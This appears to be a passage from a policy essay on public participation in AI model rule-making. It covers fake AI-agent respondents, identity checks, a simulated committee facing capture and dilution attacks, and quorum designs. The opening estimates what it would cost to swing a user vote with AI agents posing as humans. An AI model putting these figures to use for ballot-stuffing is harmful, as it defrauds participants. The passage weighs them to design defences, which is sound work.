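The cost of running agents is a weaker defence for a vote than for a survey. The only agent that passed every test Zhang and colleagues ran it on cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Running it for the fee would lose money, but a company with $10 million at stake in a vote might still do it. At $6.23 per vote, the 10,001 votes needed at 0.1% turnout would cost about $62,000. The real cost could be higher or lower, depending on how hard it was to create accounts.

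Fake respondents could also distort a recruited panel. If real participants were evenly split and every fake one supported a rule, a panel with 6% fakes would show 53% support, and one with 41% would show about 70%. A 60% threshold would block the rule in the first case but not the second. This is a worst case, because fake respondents who only want the fee have no reason to vote the same way.

### What identity checks can and can't do

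*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms require little proof that a participant is human. Several projects aim to provide it. World ID uses biometric checks to give each person a single credential. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a proposed voting system that would use the European Union's digital identity wallet. It also describes Human Passport, a service that combines evidence such as online activity, biometrics and other people's vouching. The paper adds that methods of proving personhood are not yet in large-scale use. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every program that connects to a website.

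With all of these checks, a credential guarantees one person per vote only if people can't sell it, share it or have automated agents generate it, as *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. A verified person can also have an AI write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "ID-checked" participants, where 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Copying and pasting don't prove AI use, but the identity check couldn't rule it out.

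Nor would a check stop 10,001 real members of a campaign, and it shouldn't, since they are entitled to vote.

Strict identity checks also affect turnout. If only 5 million of 100 million users complete the check, a quorum of 1% of all users requires 20% of eligible voters to take part. The developer has to decide whether the quorum applies to all users or only to verified ones. In either case, people without a suitable phone or identity document may lose their vote.

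### A simulated constitution under attack

A committee can screen proposals before they become binding, which limits the damage from fake or malicious participants. Beltoft and colleagues tested this in their simulation of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, with 25 seats for developers and 25 for citizens chosen by lot. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a rule. The committee admits a proposal if at least 25 of its 50 members vote for it.

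Bad actors use one of two attacks. In a capture attack, they propose harmful rules. In a dilution attack, they flood the committee with false claims that people disagree about existing rules, so that it runs out of time for real business. A run counts as a success if at least 90% of the rules in the final constitution are harmless.

At least 95% of runs succeeded when bad actors made up to 55% of the citizens under capture, 80% under dilution and 65% under a mixture of the two attacks. Under capture, the process failed quite suddenly. With 60% bad actors, the constitution was 98% harmless in the median run, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

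The dilution figure makes the process look stronger than it was. Few harmful rules got in, but only 40% of harmless proposals did, on average across all levels of bad actors. The committee could handle just 20 items per round and had a backlog of 465 even when everyone was honest.

The results depend heavily on the 25 developers, all of whom Beltoft and colleagues assume to be honest. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful rule by mistake 15% of the time, and a bad member does so 95% of the time. The number of votes it can expect is therefore:

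(0.95 × bad members) + (0.15 × honest members)

This reaches 25 when about 22 members are bad. That means 22 of the 25 citizen members if developers hold half the seats, or 22 of 50 if citizens hold every seat. The table compares this calculation with the published results for a mixed attack in which at least 75% of citizens are bad.

| Developers' share of seats | Share of citizen members who must be bad to admit harmful rules | Harmless share of the constitution under heavy attack (median) |
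|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| A quarter | 58% | 0% |
| Half | 88% | 58% |
| Three quarters | Impossible | 100% |

The calculated 88% is higher than the 55% the process withstood under capture because the calculation describes an average vote. In the simulation, the lottery sometimes picked unusually many bad citizens, and a few harmful rules were enough to make a run fail.

Giving developers three quarters of the seats makes the constitution safe only because the simulation assumes that they are honest. If they wanted a harmful rule that suited the company, the extra seats would help them pass it. They could also outvote the citizens on everything, which Arnstein would call placation. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement reduces citizens' power.

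The simulation also assumes that everyone chosen for the committee agrees to serve. If 30% of citizens are bad and they are twice as likely as others to accept a seat, about 46% of the citizen members would be bad, enough to capture an all-citizen committee.

Beltoft and colleagues didn't vary the 50% admission threshold, but their voting probabilities allow a rough estimate of what a two-thirds threshold would do. Honest members vote for a harmless rule 85% of the time, and bad members 5% of the time.

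| Votes needed to admit a rule | Bad members needed to admit a harmful rule | Bad members needed to block a harmless rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | About 22 | About 22 |
| 34 of 50 | About 33 | About 11 |

A higher threshold makes capture harder but obstruction easier. That is worthwhile if new rules are the main danger, but not if the existing rules are already causing harm.

### One rule change, three designs

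Suppose employers use a developer's model to screen job applications. Under the current rule, each employer decides whether the model tells rejected applicants the main reason for their rejection. Someone proposes that the model should tell any rejected applicant who asks. The developer has 100 million users, and 56% of participants support the change in each design below. The thresholds are illustrative.

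| Design | Threshold announced beforehand | Result | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel of 1,000 people | A majority obliges the developer to reply with reasons | Met, with 560 in favour | The developer publishes the result but needn't reply |
| Binding assembly of 150 people | 90 votes in favour | Missed, with 84 in favour | The assembly may amend the text and vote again; a second failure makes the result advisory |
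| Binding vote among users | A majority, and at least 150,000 votes in favour | Met, with 168,000 in favour out of 300,000 | A randomly chosen panel makes the binding decision |

The advisory panel needs no quorum because meeting its threshold only obliges the developer to reply. The developer might say that some explanations would reveal information about other applicants, and suggest different wording. If it ignored the panel, everyone could see that it had broken its promise to reply.

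The assembly's threshold of 90 votes, or 60%, guards against an unrepresentative sample. If the public would be evenly split after hearing the evidence, 150 randomly chosen people would produce a majority for the change nearly half the time but reach 90 votes less than 1% of the time. But a change that 60% of the public would support after hearing the evidence would pass only about half the time. The developer counts the 90 votes against all 150 seats, so opponents gain nothing by walking out.

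With 84 votes, supporters are six short. Amending the text could help them win over opponents, perhaps by exempting very small employers. It also gives lobbyists a reason to approach members, since changing six votes could decide the outcome. Activists can't pack a randomly chosen assembly, but its small size makes each member worth persuading or bribing. The organisers would need to control contact with members and publish who had given evidence.

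The user vote assumes 0.3% turnout, about the same as the highest turnout in Facebook's user votes. Under a 30% turnout quorum, the change would have failed because turnout was 29.7 million voters too low. The approval quorum of 150,000 is achievable and would stop a campaign with 50,000 supporters from passing a rule alone. Another 36,001 opponents could still have defeated the change, so the developer would have to verify voters' identities.

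If only 250,000 people had voted, the 140,000 in favour would have fallen short of the threshold. Sending the question to a random panel keeps the decision from reverting to the developer when turnout is low. The panel could use the assembly's rules, but it would need a final default in case it also fell short. The developer should draw the panel from the general public, since many of the job applicants affected by the rule don't use the model and had no vote the first time.
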